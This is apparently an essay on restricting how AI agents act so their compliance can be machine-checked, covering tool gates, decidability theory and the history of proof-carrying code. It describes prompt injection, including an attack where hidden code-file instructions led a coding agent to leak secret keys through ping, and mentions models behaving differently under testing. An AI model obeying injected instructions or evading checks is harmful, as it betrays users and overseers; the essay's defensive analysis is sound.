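# Trading capability for verifiability by restricting how AI agents are built

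## What would it mean to build an AI agent whose compliance can be checked?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts by calling tools, such as an email client or a payment system, or by writing programs that call them. Developers mostly try to make agents behave well by training them and then testing them. Another approach is to restrict what an agent can express or do enough that a machine can check whether its actions obey a stated rule. The developer gives up some capability in exchange for verifiability. Computer scientists made the same trade with ordinary programs in the 1990s, when they began attaching proofs of safety so that whoever received a program could check its proof before running it.

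### How a present-day agent works

The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. Surrounding software, often called a harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no further call, which may be after hundreds of calls. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same loop in the company's own coding agent, Claude Code, and explains how a developer's code can inspect,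 change or block a call before it runs.

That point matters because the model can affect the world only through such calls. A hypothetical office assistant reads the invoices that arrive in the office's mailbox and pays them from the office's bank account. It may pay only approved suppliers, and no more than 2,000 euros in total per calendar month. Anyone can email the office, so a fraudster could send an "invoice" containing instructions addressed to the agent, which security researchers call prompt injection.

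### Why testing leaves gaps

The office could run the assistant on a few thousand old invoices and count the mistakes. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for putting an upper bound on the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure not seen in any earlier session. The bound stays valid whenever the tester decides to stop. Li, Hays and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they grouped into 538 kinds. The true probability started at around 15%. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that it had fallen below 10%, so almost one session in ten could still show a new kind of failure.

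Rare failures are even harder to detect by testing. If the invoice assistant breaks a rule in one session out of 10,000, the chance that 3,045 independent test sessions all miss it is 0.9999^3045, or about 74%. Li and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't account for how much harm a failure does. They add that no method based on sampling can bound the expected harm if an undetectably rare event can do unlimited damage.

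Sampling also requires knowing how the test sessions relate to the real ones. A fraudster looks for an email that works, which may not resemble a typical email. The model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. They also observed that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds.

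### Policies, traces and checks

Checking compliance starts from a precise rule. An action is one tool call together with its data, such as pay(supplier, amount), and a trace is the sequence of actions that an agent has taken. A policy is a precise rule that separates the permitted actions, or sequences of actions, from the rest. The invoice assistant's policy fits on one line:

pay(s, a) may run in month m only if s ∈ Approved and spent(m) + a ≤ 2,000

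Here spent(m) is the total that the assistant has paid so far in that month. Suppose it has paid 900 and 700 euros and now proposes to pay 500. The policy would allow a payment of 500 euros on its own, but forbids it here because the total would come to 2,100. A payment of 400 would be allowed. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) treats agents that do security work the same way. A run is a finite trace of externally visible events, and each event must be admissible given the events before it, which includes staying within any budgets. Any violation of such a policy occurs at an identifiable step, and a gate in front of the tools can refuse that step. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterized the policies that this kind of monitor can enforce.

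A check is sound if it never passes anything that breaks the policy, and complete if it never rejects anything that obeys the policy. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines both properties for gates on tool-using agents, under the names soundness and transparency. Either one alone is easy to achieve, since refusing every payment is sound and approving every payment is complete. Suppose an office with a monthly budget of 2,000 euros limits its assistant to 20 payments a month of at most 100 euros each. This check is sound, because 20 × 100 = 2,000, and it is trivial to program. But it is not complete, because it rejects a 900-euro invoice even in a month with no other spending. Keeping a running total takes slightly more work and gives a check that is both sound and complete. The theory of computation implies that for some policies and some kinds of program, no check that always finishes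 can be both.

Finding an acceptable action sometimes takes far more work than confirming that it is acceptable. Suppose the office wants a selection from forty open invoices that adds up to exactly 2,000 euros. Finding one may take a long search, but anyone can check it by adding up the amounts. The selection serves as a certificate, meaning evidence that comes with an action or program and is easier to check than to find. The most general certificate is a formal proof, which a program can check step by step.

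A proof establishes a particular formal statement, called the specification. The specification includes the policy and assumptions about the tools and the world, for example that the bank deducts the stated amount plus at most a known fee, or that nobody else spends from the same account. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, includes the operating system, the isolation software, the policy and the program that permits or refuses each action in the trusted base, but deliberately leaves out the AI model. A check on a payment works the same way whether the assistant tries to pay the wrong person because a fraudster misled it, because it misread a digit or because it has aims of its own.

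### Which parts of "behave properly" fit into a policy

A checkable policy can include limits on approved suppliers and monthly spending, but only after the office defines them precisely. "Approved supplier" must mean an account number on a list, because otherwise a fraudster could combine an approved company's name with a different account. The budget needs a ledger, a clock that the agent cannot alter, and a decision about whether bank fees count. The policy can also include "pay no invoice twice" if invoices carry reliable numbers, and "pay only for goods that have arrived" if the warehouse records deliveries, although the check would only confirm that a delivery was recorded, not that the goods arrived.

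A gate cannot check exactly whether an invoice is genuine, a price is reasonable or a message is suspicious. Ray's running example is an assistant with access to email and payments. A gate can check a daily cap on its transfers exactly, but the rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients needs a fallible judge to decide whether a text "contains PII" (personally identifiable information). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly argues that formal policy languages cannot capture "sensitive" and "harmful", because their meaning changes with context.

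In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose a way around this. The parties to an agreement appoint an expert in advance, which may be a fixed AI model with a fixed prompt, and treat its recorded verdict as the truth. In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip on a budget of 2,000 euros and may book only hotels that the expert has rated at least 7 out of 10. A machine can check this rule, but it checks only the recorded rating, so a booking can pass even if the expert misjudged the hotel.

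The office presumably also wants its invoices paid, but a gate that can only refuse actions cannot make the assistant pay them. An assistant that never pays anyone obeys the policy perfectly. Ray proves a related result, that a gate acting before execution cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Nobody can retract a payment once it has gone out, and a gate that blocks the payment also blocks runs in which the confirmation would have come.

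### A menu of tools or a general interpreter

How much of an agent's compliance a machine can check depends heavily on how the agent is allowed to act. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a choice in mainstream agent software between control and expressiveness, and illustrates it with an agent that compiles bibliographies. Every entry the agent writes must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. One option is to give the agent a fixed set of tools, in which the only tool that can write to the file also fetches the entry from DBLP. The agent then cannot add an invented entry, but it also cannot compute with the results, so to find the earliest paper the model has to read through the entries one by one. The other option is to give the agent an interpreter that runs any program it writes. The agent can then find the earliest paper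 with a few lines of code, but it can also call the ordinary file-writing function and add a paper that does not exist.

The same choice arises with the invoice assistant. If its menu contains a single payment tool, which itself looks up the supplier and the running total, the policy holds by construction. But the assistant will be clumsy at tasks the menu's designer did not foresee, such as setting credit notes against invoices in three currencies. With an interpreter, it can quickly write a program for such a task, but the program could also edit the ledger or contact the bank by another route. The capability tax is whatever the office loses by accepting the menu, in unfinished tasks, time, money or developers' labour.

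Coding agents are close to the interpreter end. Bolin's sample configuration for Codex lists a weather-forecast tool alongside a shell, which runs arbitrary commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's list of built-in tools for Claude Code also includes a shell. Deciding command by command what a shell may run is error-prone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations but not for ping, a utility for testing connections. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and pass them to ping as part of an internet address. The computer's attempt to look up that address sent the keys to the attacker.

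### Three places to put the restriction

Some designs fall between the bare menu and the unrestricted interpreter and are meant to keep more of the capability. The restriction can be inside the model, in the language the agent uses to state its actions, or at a gate that requires a proof.

A restriction inside the model would mean designing the neural network so that someone can prove a property of all its outputs. For the invoice assistant, a useful property would be that text from an email can supply an amount or an invoice number but can never act as an instruction. Computer hardware supports a similar separation by letting an operating system mark regions of memory as writable or executable, but not both. Today's language models take in instructions and data as a single stream, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists provable separation as an open research problem, starting with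 how to define it. The opacity of the models makes a proof harder. Bengio and colleagues explain that the models have billions or trillions of parameters, and that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. If someone proved such a property, it would hold in every product that used the model. It would not cover the budget, which depends on the ledger, and the assistant could still accept a false account number as ordinary data.

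The action language is the notation in which an agent must write its actions before any of them run. Zhou and colleagues have the agent write its programs in Haskell, a programming language whose types (labels on values and functions that a machine checks before the program runs) also record what effects a program can have. In the bibliography example, the function that adds an entry to the file accepts only values of a type that the database lookup alone can create. The ordinary file-writing function has the wrong type, so a program that uses it fails the check and never starts. Sorting and filtering remain unrestricted. An invoice version could have a type for approved payees that only a lookup in the supplier list can produce. Every program that passes the check is guaranteed to have the properties that the types express, whatever led the model to write it, but the guarantee does not cover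 other properties. The monthly total depends on amounts that the program reads while running, and the simplest way to protect it is to add a check inside the payment function. Zhou and colleagues note that such combinations are normal in the field.

Ciliberto and colleagues leave the agent free to reason and plan but restrict its tool calls. Before a tool call can run, the agent must supply a proof that the agreed constraints will hold throughout the call, in every case that the model of the tools allows. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is correct. Because the agent has to find the proof and the Airlock only checks it, the policy can be any precise statement. An ordinary gate has to work out whether an action complies, so it can enforce only rules simple enough to decide on the spot. The guarantee holds for malicious agents as well as careless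 ones, as long as the trusted base is correct, including the descriptions of what the tools do.

A spending cap hardly needs a gate that requires proofs, but it shows how such a gate behaves. Suppose the invoice assistant has spent 1,600 euros this month and proposes to pay 350, with a bank fee of at most 10. The proof is simple arithmetic: 1,600 + 350 + 10 = 1,960, which is within the cap. Now suppose a direct debit of up to 60 euros, which also counts towards the budget, may clear while the payment is being made. The total could then reach 2,020, so there is no proof that the payment will stay within the cap. The gate refuses it, even if the debit would have turned out to be only 20 euros.

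## When can a machine decide whether a program complies?

A gate that checks one payment at a time has access to the supplier, the amount and the running total. Checking a program written by an agent is harder, because the program may behave differently for every email it reads, and the office wants to know before running it whether any run would break the policy. A yes-or-no question is decidable if one program can answer it correctly, in finite time, for every input. Hardly any question about what programs in a general-purpose language will do is decidable.

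### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program p and every input x, whether p eventually stops when it runs on x. Suppose someone had written such a program, halts(p, x). They could then write another program, contrary(p), which runs halts(p, p), loops forever if the answer is "yes", and stops if the answer is "no". Given its own text as input, contrary stops exactly when halts returns "no", the answer for a program that never stops. So halts gives the wrong answer for contrary.

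Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property that depends only on what a program does, not on how someone wrote it, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No program can decide such a property for all programs. The proof takes a few lines. To find out whether p stops on x, write this program for the invoice assistant:

```
def q(email):
    simulate(p, x)              # p has no access to the payment tool
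    pay(unapproved_account, 1)
```

The payment happens if and only if p stops on x. A checker that could determine, for every program, whether it complies with the supplier rule would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

Even when a theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, someone may still be able to prove that one particular program obeys the policy. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2021) draws an analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

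A checker can also give up completeness, which means it rejects some programs that comply. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of a checker that guards against endless loops by accepting only programs that stop within 100 steps. It therefore rejects programs that would stop after more than 100 steps.

Rice's theorem also does not apply to properties of a program's text. If programs in a language can reach the bank only through a function named pay, a program whose text never mentions pay cannot pay anyone, and a machine can confirm this by searching the text. The type checks that Zhou and colleagues run on an agent's Haskell programs rely on the same principle. They check how the program is written, in a language designed so that a program's text limits what it can do.

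### Languages that make the question decidable

One way to restrict a language is to limit memory. A program with n bits of memory, including the record of its position in its own code, can be in at most 2^n different states. A checker can begin at the starting state, follow every possible input and mark each state it reaches. Because the number of states is finite, this search must end. Some policies add little to the work. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending any message after reading a file, which requires one extra bit to record whether the program has read a file. A memory limit rules out lists and counters of unlimited size. An invoice assistant could work within that limit if the office set a maximum amount and a maximum email length.

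Another option is to limit loops. Meyer and Ritchie (1967) studied programs that set the number of times each loop repeats before the loop starts. Such a program always stops, and you can work out an upper limit on its running time from its text. They explain that a general language cannot offer this because a language that can describe arbitrarily complex computations can also describe infinite ones, and no procedure reliably tells the two apart.

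A program that always stops can still be impossible to check. For example, a program might read a number n, simulate p on x for n steps, and pay an unapproved account if p has stopped by then. This program needs only a bounded loop, and a checker can find out what it does for any single n by running it. But it makes the forbidden payment for some n if and only if p stops on x, so no checker can decide for every program of this kind whether it complies on all inputs. The question becomes decidable again if the office caps the size of the input.

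In a total language, every program stops on every input. A well-known example is *Gödel's T*, where a type check guarantees termination. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) illustrates the inconvenience of programming in T with the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In a general language, a program of a few lines can repeatedly subtract the smaller number from the larger until one of them reaches zero. T only allows a computation on n to call itself on n − 1, so the programmer has to add a counter that goes down by one at each step, which makes the program more complicated and slower. Less restrictive total languages allow other patterns, but none of them can express an interpreter for itself.

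Datalog, a language of rules for querying databases, does not let rules create new values. An office could write rules that approve an account if it is on the list or if an approved supplier has registered it. The rules can only derive facts about accounts already in the database, so the evaluation always finishes. For a fixed set of rules, the evaluation time grows polynomially with the size of the database. Plain Datalog cannot add up amounts, so the monthly cap would need an extension or a separate check. No algorithm can decide in general whether two sets of Datalog rules approve the same accounts in every possible database.

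An SMT solver is a program that searches for a solution to logical and arithmetic constraints, or shows that none exists. Whether it is certain to finish depends on the constraints. The problem is decidable if they only involve adding and comparing whole numbers and multiplying them by constants, which is enough for the rule that spending plus the new payment plus the fee must stay within 2,000 euros. Multiplying two unknown whole numbers, such as a quantity and a unit price in cents, makes the problem undecidable in general. If the unknowns are real numbers, the problem is decidable even with such multiplication, and Alfred Tarski found a decision procedure for it.

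These checks can still be slow. A program that reads ten characters of eight bits each has 2^80 possible inputs, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 38 million years to test them all. Even problems that use only addition, such as the earlier search for invoices with an exact total, can be slow to solve. Practical tools reason about large groups of inputs together instead of trying them one by one. This often works well, but no known method is fast in every case, even for programs with finite memory.

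### Checking before the run, during it, or changing the program

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider compare three kinds of enforcement, not all of which settle everything before the program runs. Static analysis accepts or rejects a program before it runs, and by definition it can enforce exactly the decidable policies. "Stops within 100 steps" is decidable because a program can read at most 100 symbols in that time, so the checker can try every combination. "Never writes to the part of the disk that starts the computer" is undecidable for programs written in a general-purpose language.

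A runtime monitor, such as the gate in front of the invoice assistant's payment tool, can easily enforce the rule about the disk because this doesn't require predicting what the program would do on other inputs. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are policies whose violations always show up after a finite number of steps and cannot be repaired later. A guarantee that nobody waits longer than a stated number of seconds for a shared resource is a safety property, but a guarantee that nobody waits forever is not, because any wait could still end later.

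Rules about information are harder to enforce. Whether an email reveals somebody's salary depends on what the assistant would have written if the salary had been different, and a monitor can check only the actual run. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending messages after reading the file, but this also blocks harmless messages. Monitors can be combined, so one that enforces the supplier list and another that enforces the monthly cap will together enforce both rules.

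Hamlen and colleagues found that there are nevertheless some safety properties that no monitor can enforce. A monitor that can only terminate a program cannot enforce a rule that the program must do something else before terminating. It may also detect a violation too late. Suppose a service lends a resource to one program, waits for it to report that it has finished, and then lends the resource to another. If the service cannot take the resource back, detecting that the first program has used it again does not help. To reject a false report, the monitor would have to determine whether the program will ever return to the resource, which is again the halting problem.

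Program rewriting changes a program before it runs. The new version must always obey the policy, and if the original already obeyed it, the new version must behave equivalently. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a secret file in a shared folder, where the policy is that a program must behave just as it would if the file did not exist. No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file. A rewriter can enforce it by changing the program so that every listing of the folder leaves out the file, without determining whether the original program would have misused the information. The equivalent for an AI agent is to give it a tool that omits the confidential data. Rewriting still cannot enforce some policies, such as the requirement that a program stop on at least one input.

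An office can't choose a method from these theoretical classes alone. A static check rejects a bad program before it runs and doesn't slow down the programs it accepts. A monitor slows the program down and may interrupt it halfway, for example after the assistant has paid three of five linked invoices. But a monitor is often simpler, so it is less likely to contain mistakes. Hamlen also built a rewriter for Microsoft's .NET platform, with a formal proof that its output satisfies the policy.

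### What a restricted language costs in theory

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that every total language sometimes forces programmers to write enormously longer programs. The theorem covers any total language L for functions on the natural numbers and any increasing computable function f, such as f(n) = 2^(2^n). L can express some function g for which

length of the shortest program in L > f(length of the shortest program in a general language)

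The proof resembles Turing's. For a large number m, let p₁, p₂, …, p_N be all the programs in L of length at most f(m). Let g(i) = pᵢ(i) + 1 for i from 1 to N, and g(i) = 0 for every other i. None of these programs computes g, since each pᵢ gives the wrong value at i. Any program for g in L must therefore be longer than f(m). Such a program exists, because L can store the N values in a table. In a general language, a program for g needs only an interpreter for L, the rule for computing f, and the number m. As m grows, this program grows only by the extra digits of m, so for large enough m it is shorter than m.

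Unlike L, the general language can express the interpreter. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* makes the same point in terms of proofs. In a total language, the running code must contain the reason it terminates, whereas a general language leaves the programmer to establish that reason separately.

Similar gaps appear between much simpler notations. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states, while a context-free grammar is a set of rules that can nest inside one another, as brackets do. *Descriptional Complexity of Finite Automata* (2023) recounts a result by Meyer and Fischer that, for patterns both can describe, no computable function limits how much larger the automaton may have to be than the grammar. Researchers call this a non-recursive trade-off. Juris Hartmanis found another between automata with a stack that may have several possible next moves and those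 that have only one. It remains even if each automaton of the first kind comes with a formal proof that one of the second kind could describe the same pattern. Not every restriction leads to such a trade-off. *On Measuring Non-Recursive Trade-Offs* (2009) notes that the increase in size does have a computable limit when automata with a stack and only one possible next move are converted to finite automata.

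So for any total language, some functions need much longer programs than they would in a general one, but those functions may not include invoices or any other useful task. The function g in Blum's theorem is built only to differ from short programs. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* answers this objection with the greatest common divisor, a natural problem that T already handles badly. That example counts against T more than against total languages in general, because a total language that allowed recursion on any smaller number would handle it well.

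A step limit shows that Blum's size theorem need not matter much in practice. Suppose an ordinary programming language required every program to state the maximum number of steps it may take. Every program would then stop, and a limit of 10^12 steps would add only 13 digits. Each program would give the same results as before on every input it can finish within the limit. Blum's theorem applies to this language too, but its bad cases are computations so long that writing down the number of steps would take a vast amount of space. Termination can therefore be guaranteed with little loss of capability, but the guarantee gives the office almost no information about whether the program respects the spending cap. Restrictions that let a checker reason quickly about all inputs at once sacrifice more capability.

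### Building AI from operations that always halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying the idea of a restricted class to whole AI systems. It concludes from Rice's theorem that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture instead of trying to verify it in an arbitrary finished model. The proposal assumes a judge, a computable function J(i, o) that returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. Developers would start with a finite set of models and operations that provably satisfy the judge, and combine them only in ways that preserve this property. This would produce an infinite family of systems, all aligned by construction.

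Melo and colleagues' main example is a neural network with a fixed number of layers. Each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the network always halts. If the input has L bits, a checker can try all 2^L inputs, which makes alignment "decidable, though intractable". A design that needs less computation puts a filter after the network. If the judge rejects an output, the filter replaces it with a dummy output that the judge accepts. The filter isn't enough for an agent that calls its model in a loop, because the agent may never stop and the judge checks only single outputs. They therefore require the whole agent to reach a final state within a manageable number of steps, for example by using a global counter.

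Ensuring that halting is decidable does not ensure that other non-trivial properties are decidable, contrary to the paper's claim. The program that simulates p for n steps always halts, yet no algorithm can decide, for all programs of its kind, whether they ever make the forbidden payment. The neural network can be checked because its input has a fixed size. Even then, the paper's example of a tractable scale is 2^80, which corresponds to an email of only ten characters.

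Whether alignment survives composition depends on the policy. Halting survives, because one halting program followed by another also halts. Compliance with a monthly spending cap of 2,000 euros does not, because two programs that each pay 1,500 euros would together exceed it. Melo and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the allowed operations as those that preserve the desired property. But the operations they exhibit preserve halting or keep a number between 0 and 1, and these properties are far simpler than alignment. The filter could enforce the cap if the judge had access to the whole history of payments. It would then be a runtime monitor of the kind Schneider analysed, except that it would substitute a dummy action instead of terminating the program.

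Someone also has to certify the basic operations and write the judge. Melo and colleagues assume the judge exists and acknowledge that defining it would be the main practical difficulty. They suggest limiting the number of final states to about 32 so that human specialists could examine each one, but an agent can do a lot of damage before reaching a final state.

Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a utility function with a penalty that grows over time until stopping is always the better choice. This guarantees halting only if the system actually maximizes that function, but the proposal is meant to address the problem that a trained system may not pursue its intended objective. A counter outside the model can guarantee halting without that assumption. Melo and colleagues say that halting would make a system open to further checking, but would not make it aligned.

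### Does generality rule out verification?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) draws a much bleaker conclusion from the same theorem. It argues that nobody can ensure the safety of a superintelligent system, because the system could run any program and no procedure can vet every program. CSER accepted the mathematics but replied that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that they hardly ever need to worry about whether their programs will halt. The second point is much weaker now that coding agents come with a shell that runs whatever the model writes or downloads. But developers could give agents a narrower action language instead of a shell.

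Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects to Melo and colleagues. Exhaustive search can certify one fixed, finite system, although it may take impossibly long. But no general method can certify a program for every possible finite hardware configuration, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in all finite structures. His proof describes a program's run as a grid of times and memory cells, and a finite grid that ends in a halt exists only if the program halts. An office, however, needs a certificate only for the system it uses. Gumbau Mezquita answers that a truly general AI would modify itself, so the certificate would have to cover whatever it became.

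The paper therefore adds a theorem about self-modification. Let Φ be a rule that turns the text of a program into the text of its next version. If Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. This is Rice's theorem applied to the step from one version to the next. Gumbau Mezquita infers that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

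That inference fails because the theorem excludes only an algorithm that works for all starting programs, while a developer has one starting program and can also choose the rule. Suppose the invoice assistant rewrites its planning code every night but cannot alter the gate in front of the payment tool. Its behaviour may never stabilise, yet every version keeps to the cap. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem may not apply if a system can make only a fixed set of permitted changes, but counts the lost capacity for self-improvement as a drawback. The paper's more modest conclusion, that no checker can be sound, complete and fast for sufficiently general systems, does hold. An office that wants a sound and fast checker can give up completeness.

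### Keeping the language general and asking for a proof

A system can give up completeness and still keep the general language. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* describes how NuPRL, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof), separates a program from the proof that it terminates. The programmer can write the short version of the greatest common divisor and supply the proof alongside it. The proof may be large, but it doesn't slow the program down. Checking the proof always finishes, though searching for one may not. Proof-carrying code, in which computer scientists in the 1990s attached safety proofs to programs, relied on the same arrangement.

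Rice's theorem still implies that, in any sound proof system, some programs that obey the supplier rule have no proof that they do. Otherwise a checker could go through all possible proofs in order of length while simulating the program on more and more inputs to look for a violation. One of the two searches would eventually succeed, so the checker could decide compliance for every program, which the theorem rules out.

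Long proofs cause trouble well before that limit. As Gumbau Mezquita points out, an agent that must prove its actions safe cannot take a safe action whose proof is more complex than the checker allows. How much this matters depends on the programs people want to run. A program that finds the greatest common divisor by repeated subtraction is easy to prove halting, because the sum of the two numbers shrinks with every subtraction. A programmer who cannot find such an argument for another program cannot run it, even if it is harmless.

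## How did proof-carrying code work, and what did it achieve?

George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, first applied proof-carrying code to a problem in operating systems. The kernel, the core of an operating system, has access to all the computer's memory. Some applications run much faster if the kernel runs part of their code, but a mistake in that code could then corrupt other users' data or crash the machine. A kernel could interpret the code and check each step, which is slow, or accept only digitally signed code. But a signature only identifies the supplier and doesn't show that the code is safe. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) instead required the supplier to send a proof of safety along with the program.

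### From a safety policy to a proof

The host, which is the kernel or other system that receives the program, first publishes a safety policy. The policy includes a verification-condition generator, a program that turns code into a logical formula whose proof guarantees that the code is safe. It also lists the rules that a proof may use and states a precondition, which the host guarantees will hold when the code starts. For example, the host may guarantee that a certain register (a storage slot inside the processor) holds the address of the data.

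The supplier runs the generator on the program, proves the resulting formula, and sends the code and the proof together. The host runs the generator again on the code it received, so the supplier cannot substitute an easier formula. A small checker then goes through the proof. If every step follows the rules, the host runs the code at full speed without checking it again.

The host doesn't need to trust the supplier, the compiler or the software that found the proof. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula normally changes and the proof no longer proves it. An altered package can still pass the check, but only if its code is also safe.

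To justify this guarantee, Necula and Lee defined an imaginary processor that executes the same instructions as the real one but gets stuck before any memory access that the policy forbids. They proved that a program never gets stuck on this processor if its formula has a proof. Such a program therefore behaves the same way on the real processor, which does not check memory accesses against the policy.

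### One memory read, from instruction to proof

Suppose a program reads item i from an array of n whole numbers. The array starts at address a, and each number takes up four bytes. Items are numbered from 0, so the last is item n − 1.

```
1  if i < 0, go to 5
2  if i ≥ n, go to 5
3  x := memory[a + 4i]
4  return x
5  return 0
```

The generator can work backwards from the end. The policy here demands nothing of the returned value, so lines 4 and 5 add no conditions. Line 3 is safe only if the program may read the address a + 4i, which the formula expresses as saferd(a + 4i). The program reaches line 3 only if i < n, so line 2 turns the condition into "i < n ⇒ saferd(a + 4i)", where ⇒ means "implies". Line 1 adds the condition i ≥ 0 in the same way. The precondition is that a is the start of an array of n integers. The whole formula is:

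for all a, n and i: a : array(int, n) ⇒ (i ≥ 0 ⇒ (i < n ⇒ saferd(a + 4i)))

The proof uses a rule about arrays from Necula and Lee's *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (1998). If e is the start of an array of length l, and 0 ≤ i and i < l, then e + 4i is safe to read. Assuming the three conditions in the formula and applying this rule with e = a and l = n completes the proof.

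Suppose the programmer had written "i > n" in line 2 by mistake. The program would accept i = n and read one place past the end of the array. The formula would supply only i ≤ n, which is too weak to satisfy the rule, so the supplier could not find a proof and the host would refuse the program, even if nobody had tested it with i = n.

The programmer could also delete lines 1 and 2 if the precondition already guaranteed that i was within the array. The proof would still work, and the program would be faster. Real formulas are more complicated, partly because the rules have to describe machine arithmetic, in which adding 1 to the largest 64-bit number gives 0.

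### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small programs that applications give to the kernel to select which network packets they receive. The policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and a small scratch area, and to write only to the scratch area. It also prohibited backward jumps, which prevented loops and guaranteed that every filter would stop. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, a readable notation for the processor's instructions. IP, ARP and TCP in the table are standard network protocols.

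| Packets accepted | Instructions | Code and proof together (bytes) | Time to check the proof (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The core of the checker was about five pages of C.

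Necula and Lee ran the filters on 200,000 packets from a busy university network. Their filters were about ten times as fast as equivalent filters for the Berkeley Packet Filter, an interpreter that checks memory accesses as it runs. Much of that gap probably comes from running machine code instead of interpreting it. They also compared their filters with software fault isolation, which inserts checks around a program's memory operations. This comparison is more informative because it used the same assembly code. The filters with proofs were about 25% faster, even though the inserted checks enforced a looser policy that let a filter read past the end of a packet.

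Checking the proof takes time at the start, so a filter saves time overall only after it has processed enough packets. The TCP filter overtook the interpreted version after 1,200 packets and the version with inserted checks after 28,000. The network carried about 1,000 packets per second, so 28,000 packets took about half a minute.

Finding the proofs was the hard part. Necula and Lee used their own theorem prover, which they called "admittedly a toy". It took 5 to 10 seconds per filter, and when it could not complete a proof, a programmer had to supply a missing fact about arithmetic. The prover stored these facts and eventually could handle most practical filters without help.

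Loops were even harder, because a proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true every time the loop starts another round. Necula and Lee wrote the invariants by hand for a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum. The routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. But in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula wrote that this way of producing proofs was unlikely to work for programs of realistic size. He expected more from compilers, which translate source code into machine code.

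### Compilers that write the proofs

A compiler for a type-safe language has most of the information needed for a safety proof. It tracks which values are numbers and which are addresses, and it removes a bounds check only after establishing that the check can never fail. A certifying compiler passes this information, which ordinary compilers discard, to a prover that can use it to build a proof for the machine code.

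Necula and Lee built such a compiler, called Touchstone, in three person-months. In one example, a loop adds up the elements of an array, starting with i = 0 and continuing while i is less than the array's length. The loop condition gives the upper bound on i. Touchstone detects that i starts at 0 and only increases, so it records i ≥ 0 as the invariant. The prover can then show that every read is safe, and the machine code contains no bounds checks apart from the loop condition.

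The source language was a restricted form of C that excluded pointer arithmetic and manual release of memory, because these are unsafe in general. The prototype also lacked support for floating-point numbers and recursive data structures. Necula and Lee compiled eight programs, including image filters, a sorting routine and a decompression routine. On average, the compiled programs ran about 10% faster than code from the GNU C compiler and about 12% slower than code from the computer manufacturer's compiler. Neither compiler protected against reads outside an array.

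Three of the eight programs needed a one-line precondition from the programmer before Touchstone could remove all their bounds checks. In two others, a text search and the decompression routine, the array positions depended on the contents of other data structures. Touchstone could not prove that those reads were safe, so it left the checks in. A supplier can always keep such checks, which make a program easier to prove safe but slower.

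The proofs were 2.5 times the size of the code on average. Compilation took 72% of the total time, and finding the proofs took 22%. Generating the formulas and checking the proofs took about 3% each, and a host that receives the code has to do only these two steps.

Necula and Lee then applied proof-carrying code to Java with Christopher Colby at a company called Cedilla Systems. *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* (Colby, Lee and Necula, 2000) describes a compiler that produces code for Intel processors, along with proofs that are 10% to 40% of the code's size. The compiler handled objects, exceptions and floating-point arithmetic, but not yet threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) or classes loaded while the program runs.

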